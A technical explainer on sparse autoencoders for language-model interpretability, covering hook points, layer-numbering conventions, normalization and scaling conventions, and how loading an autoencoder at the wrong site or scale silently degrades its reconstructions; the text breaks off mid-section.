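# Mismatches between how a pretrained sparse autoencoder was trained and how it is used

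## What a released sparse autoencoder expects of its input

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations in a more readable form. An activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. The SAE expresses this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary, and people can often name what those directions represent. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the small language model GPT-2 that corresponds to text inside quotation marks, and another that corresponds to profanity. Researchers use SAEs to see what a model represents while it processes text, and sometimes to change its behaviour by strengthening or removing a direction.

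Training good SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage, so most people who want an SAE download one that is already trained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

The user loads a language model (the host model) and the SAE's weights, then passes an activation from the host model to the SAE. The SAE returns a list of active directions, each of which the user can look up on a public website. This list can be wrong even when the tensor shapes match and the code runs without errors. For example, the user may have read the activation one layer too late, skipped a rescaling step, included a token that the SAE's trainers had filtered out, or run the chat version of a model when the SAE was trained on the base version's activations.

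### Activations and the places to read them

A transformer language model carries one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both read the residual stream and add their output back to it. Training an SAE means picking one point in this computation, called a hook point, recording the vectors there over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and fitting the SAE to them.

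In GPT-2 small, the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all have 768 dimensions in each of the twelve layers. An SAE with 768 inputs therefore fits in 36 places, counting only the two outputs and the residual stream at the end of each layer, but it is meant for just one of them.

### Encoder, decoder and activation rule

The SAE itself has two steps. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues,

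$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation **x** into a much longer vector **f**, with one entry for each latent, or hidden unit. The decoder produces the reconstruction by adding up the directions of the active latents, which are the columns of its weight matrix. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) used about 25,000 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs have about a million.

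The activation rule σ is what makes **f** sparse, and three versions are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU has a learned positive threshold for each latent. It keeps a value above the threshold unchanged and sets anything below it to zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest values for each token and sets the others to zero.

Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly K latents pass. The difference between this changing threshold and the usual fixed one hardly matters on the training data, but it matters a good deal on inputs unlike that data. When the inputs are too small, the latents of a JumpReLU SAE stop activating, while a TopK SAE still returns K latents for almost any input.

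Releases also differ in small conventions around these equations. Gao and colleagues subtract a learned vector from **x** before the encoder and add it back after the decoder. Lieberum and colleagues also did this in training, but then rewrote the weights so that users don't have to. Some TopK SAEs multiply each value by the length of its decoder column before ranking. A loader that gets one of these conventions wrong still produces a vector of the right shape, so checking the shape won't reveal the mistake.

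Consider a toy sparse autoencoder with two-dimensional inputs and three latents. The latents' encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and all biases are zero. The test set has two vectors, (3, 0.4) and (−1, 2). Before the activation rule is applied, the latents have values 3, 0.4 and −3 for the first vector, and −1, 2 and 1 for the second.

ReLU keeps both values for each vector and reconstructs both vectors exactly. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 drops the 0.4, so it reconstructs the first vector as (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.16, and the second exactly. TopK with K = 1 makes the same error on the first vector and reconstructs the second as (0, 2), with a squared error of 1.

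### Measuring a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In the toy case it is 2 for ReLU, 1.5 for JumpReLU and 1 for TopK.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a very lazy predictor that always answers with the mean activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}.$$

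The mean of the two toy vectors is (1, 1.2), and their squared distances from it add up to 9.28. The FVU is therefore 0 for ReLU, 0.16/9.28 ≈ 0.017 for JumpReLU and 1.16/9.28 = 0.125 for TopK. An FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean, and the FVU can exceed 1.

FVU treats every part of the activation alike, including parts that the host model hardly uses. Researchers therefore also splice the SAE into the model. They replace the activation at the hook point with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure the increase in next-token cross-entropy loss, called the delta loss.

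An SAE that explains more variance does not always give a lower spliced loss. In Bloom's set, the layer 3 SAE explains 96.97% of the variance and the layer 9 SAE 92.05%, yet the spliced loss is 3.48 at layer 3 and 3.45 at layer 9, against about 3.3 for the untouched model. Lieberum and colleagues also found consistently higher delta loss for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, at roughly comparable FVU. They suspect this is because a single sublayer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in its output is a small error in the whole.

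Some papers also report the share of the loss "recovered" relative to replacing the activation with zeros. This is a poor check on a downloaded SAE because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that, as Gao and colleagues note, even a very poor reconstruction can score well. Their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, scores 98.2% on this measure, but splicing it in raises GPT-4's loss to that expected of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

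### Why an SAE fits one set of vectors

Training a Gemma Scope SAE means choosing weights, biases and thresholds that make the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts active latents, and λ sets the price of each one. The average runs over the training activations only. Nothing in it constrains how the SAE treats vectors from anywhere else.

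The decoder bias, the part of the reconstruction that stays the same for every token, shows this dependence most clearly. Bloom initialized it to an estimate of the geometric median of the activations, a robust measure of their centre. After training, he compared the final bias of some of his SAEs with the geometric median of about 250,000 sampled activations and found the two fairly close. The bias therefore roughly matches the centre of the training activations. If new activations are centred elsewhere, the latents have to make up the difference, and some of their activity will represent an offset unrelated to the text.

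Thresholds also depend on the scale of the training data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor suite for Gemma 3, describes training with a batch-wide version of TopK and then giving each latent a JumpReLU threshold that matches the quantiles of its activations during training. According to Lieberum and colleagues, raw activation norms can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a threshold from one layer or site has no particular meaning at another.

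If we divide both of the toy SAE's test vectors by five, without changing their directions, and keep the JumpReLU thresholds at 0.5, the first vector becomes (0.6, 0.08) and activates one latent. The second becomes (−0.2, 0.4), activates no latents, and is reconstructed as zero. L0 falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and FVU rises from 0.017 to 0.56.

The least visible dependence on the training data is in the encoder weights. Each encoder row must detect its latent's direction in a mixture of others, and the best way to do that depends on which directions tend to occur together and how strongly. Lieberum and colleagues initialize each encoder as a copy of the decoder and then let the two diverge during training, so the encoder can adapt to the mixtures in its training data. Given a different mixture, it can activate latents whose directions are absent or miss ones whose directions are present.

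The choice of text makes some difference, even with the right hook point, scale and host model. The Gemma Scope SAEs for base models were trained on the kind of text used to pretrain Gemma 1. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on parts of The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The SAEs did best on a set of mathematics exercises and worst on Europarl, which is multilingual. The researchers guess that the SAEs did worst on Europarl because their training text was mostly English, and best on the mathematics because it is so formulaic.

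### What four releases record about their training

The table lists the training conditions of four releases. "Not listed" means that the release's own description of its training setup omits the condition. The precision given for OpenAI's SAEs comes from the *2-MLP_32K-OAI* page on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents. BOS and EOS are the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence.

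| | Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues | Community GPT-2 set, Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Attention head outputs before the final projection; MLP outputs after normalization; residual stream after the MLP | Same three sites | Residual stream after layer normalization in the paper; the release has further sites | Residual stream, all 12 layers |
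| Normalization in training | Division by one fixed constant, already absorbed into the released weights | Same | For each token: subtract the mean over dimensions, scale to length 1 | Not listed |
| Excluded tokens | BOS, EOS, padding | Not restated | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training sequence length | Not listed (evaluation at 1,024 tokens) | Not listed (evaluation at 1,024 tokens) | 64 tokens | Not listed |
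| Precision | float32 | Not restated | float32, from Neuronpedia | Not listed |
| Host model | Base models; a few SAEs for the 9B chat model | Base and chat models | Base model | Base model |

McDougall and colleagues discuss only what they changed from the first Gemma Scope, so "not restated" most likely means that they also excluded BOS, EOS and padding tokens and used float32 throughout. Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs were trained with the first position included. Gao and colleagues found that one of the densest latents in these SAEs always takes its largest value at the first position of the text, which would be odd if they had left that position out of training. The first position matters because its activations are often far larger than those at other positions.

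Sequence length is documented least often. Only one of the four releases gives it, and that length, 64 tokens, is shorter than many ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues list their 64-token length as a limitation because it may be too short to bring out GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

The last row of the table also omits a difference between the two suites' chat-model SAEs, which were trained on vectors from quite different text. Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in Gemma's conversation markers, so their chat-model SAEs never trained on the model's own replies. McDougall and colleagues took the base-model SAEs and trained them further on actual replies to user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

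### What the configuration contains

A checkpoint is the weight file and any configuration that comes with it. The Neuronpedia entry for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs gives a fairly full configuration: 32,768 latents, the data type float32, the hook name `blocks.2.hook_mlp_out`, a context size of 64, OpenWebText as the dataset, "standard" as the architecture and "topk" as the activation function. A program that read only the architecture field and applied ReLU would keep every positive value, although the SAE was trained to keep only the K largest.

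Of these fields, the number of latents, the data type and the activation function affect what the SAE computes. An SAE whose configuration lists the wrong hook name, context size and dataset still loads normally and gives the same output for the same vector. SAELens, the open-source library that many people use to load SAEs, similarly separates the fields needed to run the SAE from metadata. Since version 6, its configuration has stored the hook name and context size as metadata.

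Metadata helps only when somebody uses it. The card for *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, a repackaging of OpenAI's SAEs for SAELens, includes code that builds a data loader from the SAE and the host model and draws tokens or activations from the training dataset. Bloom's original code went further and created the host model, the SAE and the loader from a single file path. Users who keep these components together have few chances to go wrong. Problems start when they use the SAE separately, with their own prompts, copy of the model or hook.

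Other conditions tend to appear only in a paper's appendix or in example code, not in the configuration. The example code for OpenAI's *sparse_autoencoder* repository loads GPT-2 with `center_writing_weights=False`, a setting that affects the residual stream. A user who copies the SAE but overlooks that line may give it slightly different vectors from those it was trained on.

An SAE's identifier is also an unreliable guide to where the SAE was trained. In the SAELens loading snippet on the model card of Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the sample identifier is `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, which is the exact name of a hook point, but the warning beside it reads "Won't always be a hook point". Further down the card, the identifier `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small` gives a layer, a width and a sparsity level, but no site. The site appears only in the release name, which ends in `resid_post`. Without the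 release name, a user who knows the layer still has three possible sites to choose from.

Cards also contain plain mistakes. This card is for the SAEs of the 4-billion-parameter chat model, but one sentence attributes a folder of them to the 270-million-parameter base model, apparently a leftover from another card. The loading example here tries to load layer 12 from a folder that covers four layers, and McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for a model of this size. If the folder matches the paper, the example fails immediately, so the user will notice the mistake.

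### Mismatches that raise an error and mismatches that do not

Some mismatches cause software errors. PyTorch, which most of this code is built on, raises an error if the user tries to multiply a 768-dimensional vector by an encoder built for 2,304 dimensions. It also raises one if the user tries to multiply float32 weights by bfloat16 inputs without first converting one of them. A hook name missing from the host model also causes an error, as does an identifier missing from the release.

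Checking the input's shape and data type catches very few mismatches. Activations from a neighbouring layer have the same width, and so does the output of a different sublayer, at least in GPT-2. (In Gemma Scope, the attention SAEs read the concatenated heads before the final projection, where the width can differ from that of the residual stream, so a mix-up there may raise an error.) A wrong scale, an unfiltered BOS token, a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a fine-tuned host model all leave the shapes unchanged. Converting the data type to clear an error can itself introduce rounding. A user can even load a transcoder by mistake, since both Gemma Scope suites include some. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its input and output vectors are the same size, as in an SAE, but comparing them gives the user no useful information.

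In these cases the user can compare their own L0, FVU and delta loss with the values that the trainers published for the same SAE. In Bloom's GPT-2 set, L0 is about 12 at layer 0 and 71 at layer 9, so 60 active latents per token would be ordinary at layer 9 but a clear sign of trouble at layer 0. Google records the exact L0 of each Gemma Scope 2 SAE in its `config.json` file, which makes L0 easy to check. Comparing L0 is nearly useless with a TopK SAE, because L0 comes out at K whether or not the input is right, so the user has to look at the reconstruction error instead.

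## Reading activations from the wrong place

The phrase "a layer 12 SAE" is ambiguous because a transformer block computes about ten vectors that someone could train an SAE on, most with the same number of dimensions.

### The vectors in one block

Gemma 2 makes a good example because its blocks have more of these vectors than most. They use RMSNorm, an operation that divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned number, called a gain:

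$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g} \odot \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

Many models normalize only the input of each sublayer. Gemma 2 also normalizes the output just before adding it to the residual stream, which makes four normalizations per block.

A block starts with the residual stream **r**_pre. It normalizes a copy and passes it to the attention heads, then joins the heads' outputs end to end into one vector, **z**. It multiplies **z** by an output matrix W_O, normalizes the result and adds it to the residual stream, which is now **r**_mid. The MLP half follows the same pattern: the block normalizes a copy of **r**_mid to get **u**, runs the MLP on it, normalizes the output and adds it. In symbols,

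$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{pre}} + \text{RMSNorm}(W_O\,\mathbf{z}), \qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{post}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{mid}} + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{MLP}(\mathbf{u})).$$

The table shows where two large suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, read their inputs. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the 256 SAEs and transcoders in *Llama Scope* on Llama-3.1-8B, with two widths at each of four sites in all 32 layers. Two of the table's rows don't exist for Llama because its blocks have no closing normalizations.

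| Vector, in order | Size in Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Llama Scope, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | 2,304 | | |
| Normalized attention input | 2,304 | | |
| Joined head outputs, **z** | 2,048 | Attention SAEs | |
| Attention output after W_O | 2,304 | | Attention SAEs |
| The same after the closing norm | 2,304 | | Does not exist |
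| Residual stream after attention | 2,304 | | |
| Normalized MLP input, **u** | 2,304 | Transcoder input | Transcoder input |
| MLP output | 2,304 | | MLP SAEs |
| The same after the closing norm | 2,304 | MLP SAEs | Does not exist |
| Residual stream after the MLP | 2,304 | Residual SAEs | Residual SAEs |

### Layer numbers

The residual stream after one block is the residual stream before the next. TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, has a name for each position, so most of these vectors have two names. For example, `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` are the same vector.

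The same layer number can also refer to two different vectors. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use names such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, so his layer 8 SAE was trained on the input to block 8. OpenAI's "resid post" SAE for layer 8 was trained on the output of that block. Comparing the two SAEs on a single set of "layer 8" activations therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common way to load open models, uses another numbering. On request, it returns a list called `hidden_states`, whose first entry is by convention the embedding that enters the first block, so a model with 26 blocks returns 27 entries. Counting both from zero, entry 20 is the input to block 20. Lieberum and colleagues also count from zero, but their residual SAEs read the output of a block, so their layer 20 SAE needs entry 21.

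For most models, the library applies the model's last normalization before storing the final entry in the list. The layer 25 SAE for Gemma 2 2B was trained on the last block's output before that normalization. No entry contains that vector, so the user has to attach a hook to the block itself. These details have depended on the model's code and the library version, so it's worth checking an entry against the output of such a hook once.

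Published work can also be unclear about which layer activations come from. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to predict the errors of a Gemma Scope residual SAE from the outputs of SAEs at earlier components. The paper's equation builds the residual stream at each layer from the previous layer's residual stream and that layer's own attention and MLP outputs. But for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the experiment used the attention and MLP SAEs from layer 19.

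Using sublayer SAEs from the preceding block is correct if "layer 20" means the input to block 20. But in Gemma Scope's numbering, the layer 20 residual SAE is trained on the output of block 20, so the matching sublayers are those of layer 20. The paper's wording is consistent with either meaning. If the sublayer SAEs did come from one block too early, earlier components could explain more of the error than the reported maximum of about 10%.

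### Attention and MLP outputs

Llama Scope (He et al.) includes a table that compares its suite with Gemma Scope and lists the same four sites for both: R (residual stream), A (attention), M (MLP) and TC (transcoder). However, A means the joined head outputs before the output matrix W_O in Gemma Scope, and the output of the attention layer in Llama Scope. The Gemma Scope 2 model card (McDougall et al.) calls the folder for SAEs trained on the joined head outputs `attn_out`, which is easily confused with TransformerLens's `hook_attn_out`, a vector that comes after W_O.

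Confusing **z**, the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, with W_O**z** raises an error in Gemma 2 2B, because **z** has 2,048 dimensions (eight heads of 256) and the residual stream has 2,304. In Llama-3.1-8B both have 4,096 dimensions (32 heads of 128), and in GPT-2 small both have 768 (12 heads of 64). A user who is used to reading **z** for Gemma Scope will therefore see no error after doing the same for Llama Scope, whose attention SAEs were trained on W_O**z**, although dimension 5 of **z** has no special connection with dimension 5 of W_O**z**.

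Multiplying the decoder direction of a Gemma Scope attention latent by W_O, and then by the gains of the normalization applied to the attention output, gives the direction that the latent adds to the residual stream. It doesn't give the length, because the normalization also divides by a number that depends on the whole attention output for that token.

In Gemma 2, the MLP's output vector has the same dimension before and after the closing normalization, so confusing the two versions doesn't raise an error. The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face's code puts the normalization in a separate module, and a hook on the MLP module returns the vector before normalization.

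Suppose the MLP output is (3, 4) and the normalization's gains are 2 and 0.5. The root mean square is about 3.54. Dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13), and multiplying by the gains gives (1.70, 0.57). The vector is now shorter, and its direction has changed by about 35°. Rescaling can correct the length but not the direction, so the user can't repair a wrong reading by multiplying it by a single number.

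### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's normalized input, **u**, so it has two hook points. The user reads **u** at the first and feeds it to the transcoder, then either compares the transcoder's prediction with the MLP's output at the second or replaces that output with the prediction.

The phrase "normalized input" can mean two things, because the gain may or may not be part of it. If **u**₀ is the vector after the division but before the gain, the MLP's input matrix W_in acts on it as follows:

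$$W_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{g} \odot \mathbf{u}_0) = \left(W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\mathbf{g})\right)\mathbf{u}_0.$$

Multiplying each column of W_in by its gain and setting all the gains to 1 therefore leaves the MLP's output unchanged. This is called folding the gain into the weights. It changes only the vector at the hook point, from **g** ⊙ **u**₀ to **u**₀.

Lieberum and colleagues folded the gains in this way before recording the inputs for their transcoders. A user who loads Gemma 2 2B with its original weights and reads the vector after the normalization gets **g** ⊙ **u**₀. With the toy numbers above, the transcoder would receive (1.70, 0.57), although it was trained on vectors like (0.85, 1.13). This is easy to check, because RMSNorm without its gain gives every vector the length √d, which is √2304 = 48 in this model. If the input lengths vary, the gain is still being applied.

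Lieberum and colleagues provide loading code that does the folding, but only for the normalizations before attention, before the MLP and at the end of the model. Each of these feeds directly into matrices that can absorb the gain. The closing normalizations feed into the residual stream, which has no matrix to absorb it. Moving their gain back into the MLP's output matrix doesn't work either, because that would change the root mean square that the normalization divides by.

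Replacing an MLP SAE with a transcoder can also raise the loss even when the user reads activations from the right places. At equal sparsity, the Gemma Scope transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP SAEs did, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including Gemma's different MLP design and an implementation error in either study.

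Transcoders don't all take the same kind of input. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the model's MLPs together. The model card from McDougall and colleagues describes their inputs as the residual stream values just before each MLP, which, taken literally, means **r**_mid without any normalization. The same release has crosscoders, SAE-like models trained on the residual streams of four layers joined into one vector. If a user joins the four in the wrong order, the input still has the right size.

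### Libraries that rewrite the weights

Two people can load the same model, run the same text and read the same named hook point but get different vectors, because some libraries rewrite a model's weights when loading it. The rewritten model predicts the same next-token probabilities, but its internal activations are different.

Folding the gain is one such rewrite. Another applies to models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and the Pythia models. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean over its dimensions, and it also has a learned bias. It therefore removes the mean of the residual stream before every sublayer and before the final prediction. A vector (5, 1, 3) and its centred version (2, −2, 0) have exactly the same effect on the rest of the model.

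According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* page, the option `center_writing_weights` subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, including the token and position embeddings and the output matrices. A related option, `center_unembed`, centres the weights that produce the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. This changes the logits but not the probabilities.

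Neither form of centring suits Gemma 2. The model uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so removing the mean would change what the model computes. According to the TransformerLens page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, folding can be used with RMSNorm only when the centring and bias options are off. Gemma 2 also passes its logits through a function that limits their size, so adding a constant to all of them before this step changes the probabilities. Lieberum and colleagues turn off both centring options in their loading code.

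In a LayerNorm model, the two main rewrites affect different vectors:

| Vector | After folding the normalization | After centring the writing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Same | Loses its mean |
| Joined head outputs before W_O | Same | Same |
| Attention and MLP outputs | Same | Lose their mean |
| Normalized input of a sublayer | Loses gain and bias | Same |

(The joined head outputs aren't entirely safe. TransformerLens can also move the bias of the attention values into the output bias, which shifts **z** by a constant vector in models that have such a bias, like GPT-2.)

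An SAE trained on centred residual streams never received inputs with a component along (1, 1, …, 1), so training did not determine how its latents respond to that component. If the SAE is then given uncentred vectors, each latent's pre-activation shifts by the vector's mean times the sum of that latent's encoder weights, which may push some latents across their thresholds. The decoder was also never trained to reproduce the mean, so most of the mean ends up in the reconstruction error.

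Centering the weights that write to the residual stream doesn't affect SAEs that subtract each vector's own mean before encoding. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs subtract this mean, so the `center_writing_weights=False` line in OpenAI's example code changes the residual stream but not the SAEs' latents. Many other SAEs subtract a learned bias instead, which doesn't remove the effect of centering because the bias is the same for every token, while the mean of the residual stream varies from token to token.

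This mistake has recently become easier to make because the defaults changed. The older loading class in TransformerLens, `HookedTransformer`, folds LayerNorm and centres the weights by default. Version 3 deprecates it in favour of `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the original Hugging Face weights. Users who want the old activations have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. If someone switches an old script to the new class but keeps the same SAE, the script may run without an error on activations that differ from the SAE's training data.

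### What a one-layer mistake costs

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar residual streams. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the average angle between layers in three Pythia models over 10 million tokens. Its tables of grouped layers imply that the closest pair of neighbours is about 34° apart in the 160-million-parameter model, 28° in the 410-million and 25° in the 1-billion. Leaving out the last layer, the most distant layers are more than 80° apart, which is nearly perpendicular.

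A vector at 30° to the old direction still has 87% of its length along that direction. Many of the same latents will therefore activate, and the results will look plausible. But 25% of the vector's squared length lies in other directions, for which the SAE may have no suitable latents.

Angles like these can make layers look more alike than they are, because a constant offset shared by all tokens makes the vectors point in more similar directions. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activation at each layer before comparing neighbouring layers. The layers were still fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

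Lawson and colleagues also tested the effect of applying an SAE one layer away from where it was trained. They trained an SAE on each layer of Pythia-70m, which has six blocks, and then applied every SAE to every layer except the last. Each cell in the table gives FVU, then delta loss.

| Activations from | SAE for this layer | SAE for the layer before | SAE for the layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
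| Layer 0 | 0.07 / 0.18 | | 0.30 / 0.87 |
| Layer 1 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 1.30 | 0.43 / 0.88 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 2.31 | 0.34 / 1.37 |
| Layer 3 | 0.09 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 1.87 | 0.40 / 1.65 |
| Layer 4 | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 1.66 | |

With an SAE from one layer away, FVU is three to five times as high as with the right SAE, and the loss increase is two and a half to five times as high. A user who looks only at the active latents could easily miss this damage. The SAE still explains more than half of the variance, and because these are TopK SAEs with K = 32, L0 is 32 in every cell of the table.

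At all three layers with a neighbour on both sides, the SAE from the later layer raised the loss less than the SAE from the earlier one. A likely reason is that the later residual stream still contains much of what was in the earlier one, so the later SAE has directions for it, while the earlier SAE could not learn directions for what the next block adds. If this holds for other models, the usual Hugging Face mistake raises the loss less than the opposite mistake and is harder to notice, because using entry 20 with Gemma Scope's layer 20 SAE gives a later SAE an earlier activation.

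The figures for Pythia-70m probably overstate the damage in larger models. Pythia-70m has only six blocks, so each one does a larger share of the computation than a block in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. But Lawson and colleagues standardized their activations to zero mean and unit variance, which removed the differences in scale between layers. An SAE with a fixed scaling constant would also be affected by those differences, because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. The damage may also grow unevenly with distance. In Pythia-410m, they saw a sharp change in FVU between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5.

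A single SAE can still cover several layers if it is trained on all of them. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all the layers of Pythia-70m, and it reached an FVU between 0.07 and 0.14 on the five layers in the table, almost as good as SAEs trained separately on each layer. Ghilardi and colleagues trained one SAE for each group of similar neighbouring layers, which raised FVU by about 0.015 compared with one SAE per layer. They gave the last layer its own SAE because its errors followed a different pattern. So the high errors in the table come mostly from training each SAE on a single layer, and less from any basic incompatibility between neighbouring layers.

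Even with an SAE that covers all layers, the choice of layer affects which latents a user finds. Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that this layer differed between tokens. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active through the later ones. A user who reads one layer too early may therefore get a low reconstruction error and still miss the latent they are looking for.

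Translating activations between layers with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps from each layer's output to the final layer's, may not correct an off-by-one reading. When Lawson and colleagues applied these maps while training and testing their single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70m, the SAEs did worse on layers other than their own. With the layer 1 SAE on layer 2 activations, for example, the loss increase rose from 2.31 without the maps to 5.77 with them.

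Both groups studied only the residual stream, where neighbouring layers share most of their content. The MLP outputs of neighbouring blocks don't share content in this way, because each MLP computes its output afresh, and the same is true of attention outputs. Using a layer 11 MLP SAE on layer 12 MLP outputs should therefore do more harm than the same mistake in the residual stream.

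## Normalization, scaling constants and thresholds

Most trainers rescale activations before passing them to the SAE, so a vector from the right hook point can still be tens of times too long or too short. The user needs to know which rescaling the trainers used and whether the released weights already include it.

### Why trainers rescale activations

The training objective is sensitive to the large differences in activation norm between layers and sites. Suppose activations have a norm of about 10 at one layer and 1,000 at another. A latent that accounts for 1% of the squared norm lowers the squared error by 1 at the first layer and by 10,000 at the second. If the sparsity penalty adds λ = 5 to the loss for each active latent, it outweighs the reduction in error at the first layer and is negligible at the second. The same λ would therefore give the first layer's SAE far too few active latents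 and the second layer's far too many.

Training JumpReLU thresholds adds another setting that depends on scale, the width of the window used to estimate their gradients. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change which latents are active, so ordinary gradients can't train it. Lieberum and colleagues instead estimate a gradient from the values that fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. If the window is too narrow, the thresholds don't train and the SAE never becomes sparse. If it is too wide, the estimates are biased and the reconstructions get worse. Because they rescaled the activations first, they could use a width of 0.001 for every SAE in Gemma Scope.

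### Three conventions

Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one constant, C, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}}}{C}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}} \rVert^2}.$$

A few extremely long vectors, such as those at the first token, can inflate this average.

Anthropic's 2024 training recipe, by Conerly and colleagues, also uses one constant but sets the mean norm to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. He and colleagues do the same in Llama Scope:

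$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}} \rVert}\;\mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}}.$$

For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, √d is 48, so a typical vector would have a norm of about 1 under Gemma Scope's convention and about 48 under Anthropic's. The ratio is slightly above 48 unless all the norms are equal, because their root mean square is at least as large as their mean. The training library SAELens has a setting, `expected_average_only_in`, for normalizing with one constant, and its *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends this setting to users who want to match Anthropic's setup.

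Gao and colleagues normalize each token's activation vector separately for OpenAI's SAEs. They subtract the vector's mean over its dimensions and then scale the result to length 1, so (5, 1, 3) becomes (0.71, −0.71, 0). To put a reconstruction back into the host model, the user has to multiply it by the centred vector's length (2.83 in this example) and then add the mean (3) to every dimension.

| Convention | Used by | Typical input norm at d = 2,304 | Can the weights absorb it? |
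|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, unit mean squared norm | Gemma Scope | About 1 | Yes |
| One constant, mean norm √d | Anthropic's 2024 recipe, Llama Scope | About 48 | Yes |
| Centre and scale each token | OpenAI | Exactly 1 | No, because the divisor changes with each token |

With per-token normalization, the SAE receives exactly the same input even if the host model's activations are all twice as long as in training. But if the user skips the normalization, the size of the error varies from token to token, so no single correction fixes it.

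The conventions also affect published reconstruction errors. Per-token scaling changes FVU, while multiplying all activations and reconstructions by the same constant doesn't, because the numerator and denominator grow or shrink by the same factor. Suppose one activation has norm 100 and a squared error of 100, another has norm 10 and a squared error of 10, and the mean activation is zero. FVU on the raw vectors is 110/10,100, or about 0.011. After scaling both to length 1, it is 0.055, because the shorter vector now counts as much as the longer one. Gao and colleagues compute their errors after normalizing, so a user who checks one of their SAEs on raw vectors will get a different FVU even if everything else is right.

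### Folding the constant into the weights

Once training is over, trainers can rewrite the SAE so that it takes raw activations directly. Lieberum and colleagues start from the SAE as they trained it, with the division by C and the subtraction of the decoder bias written out:

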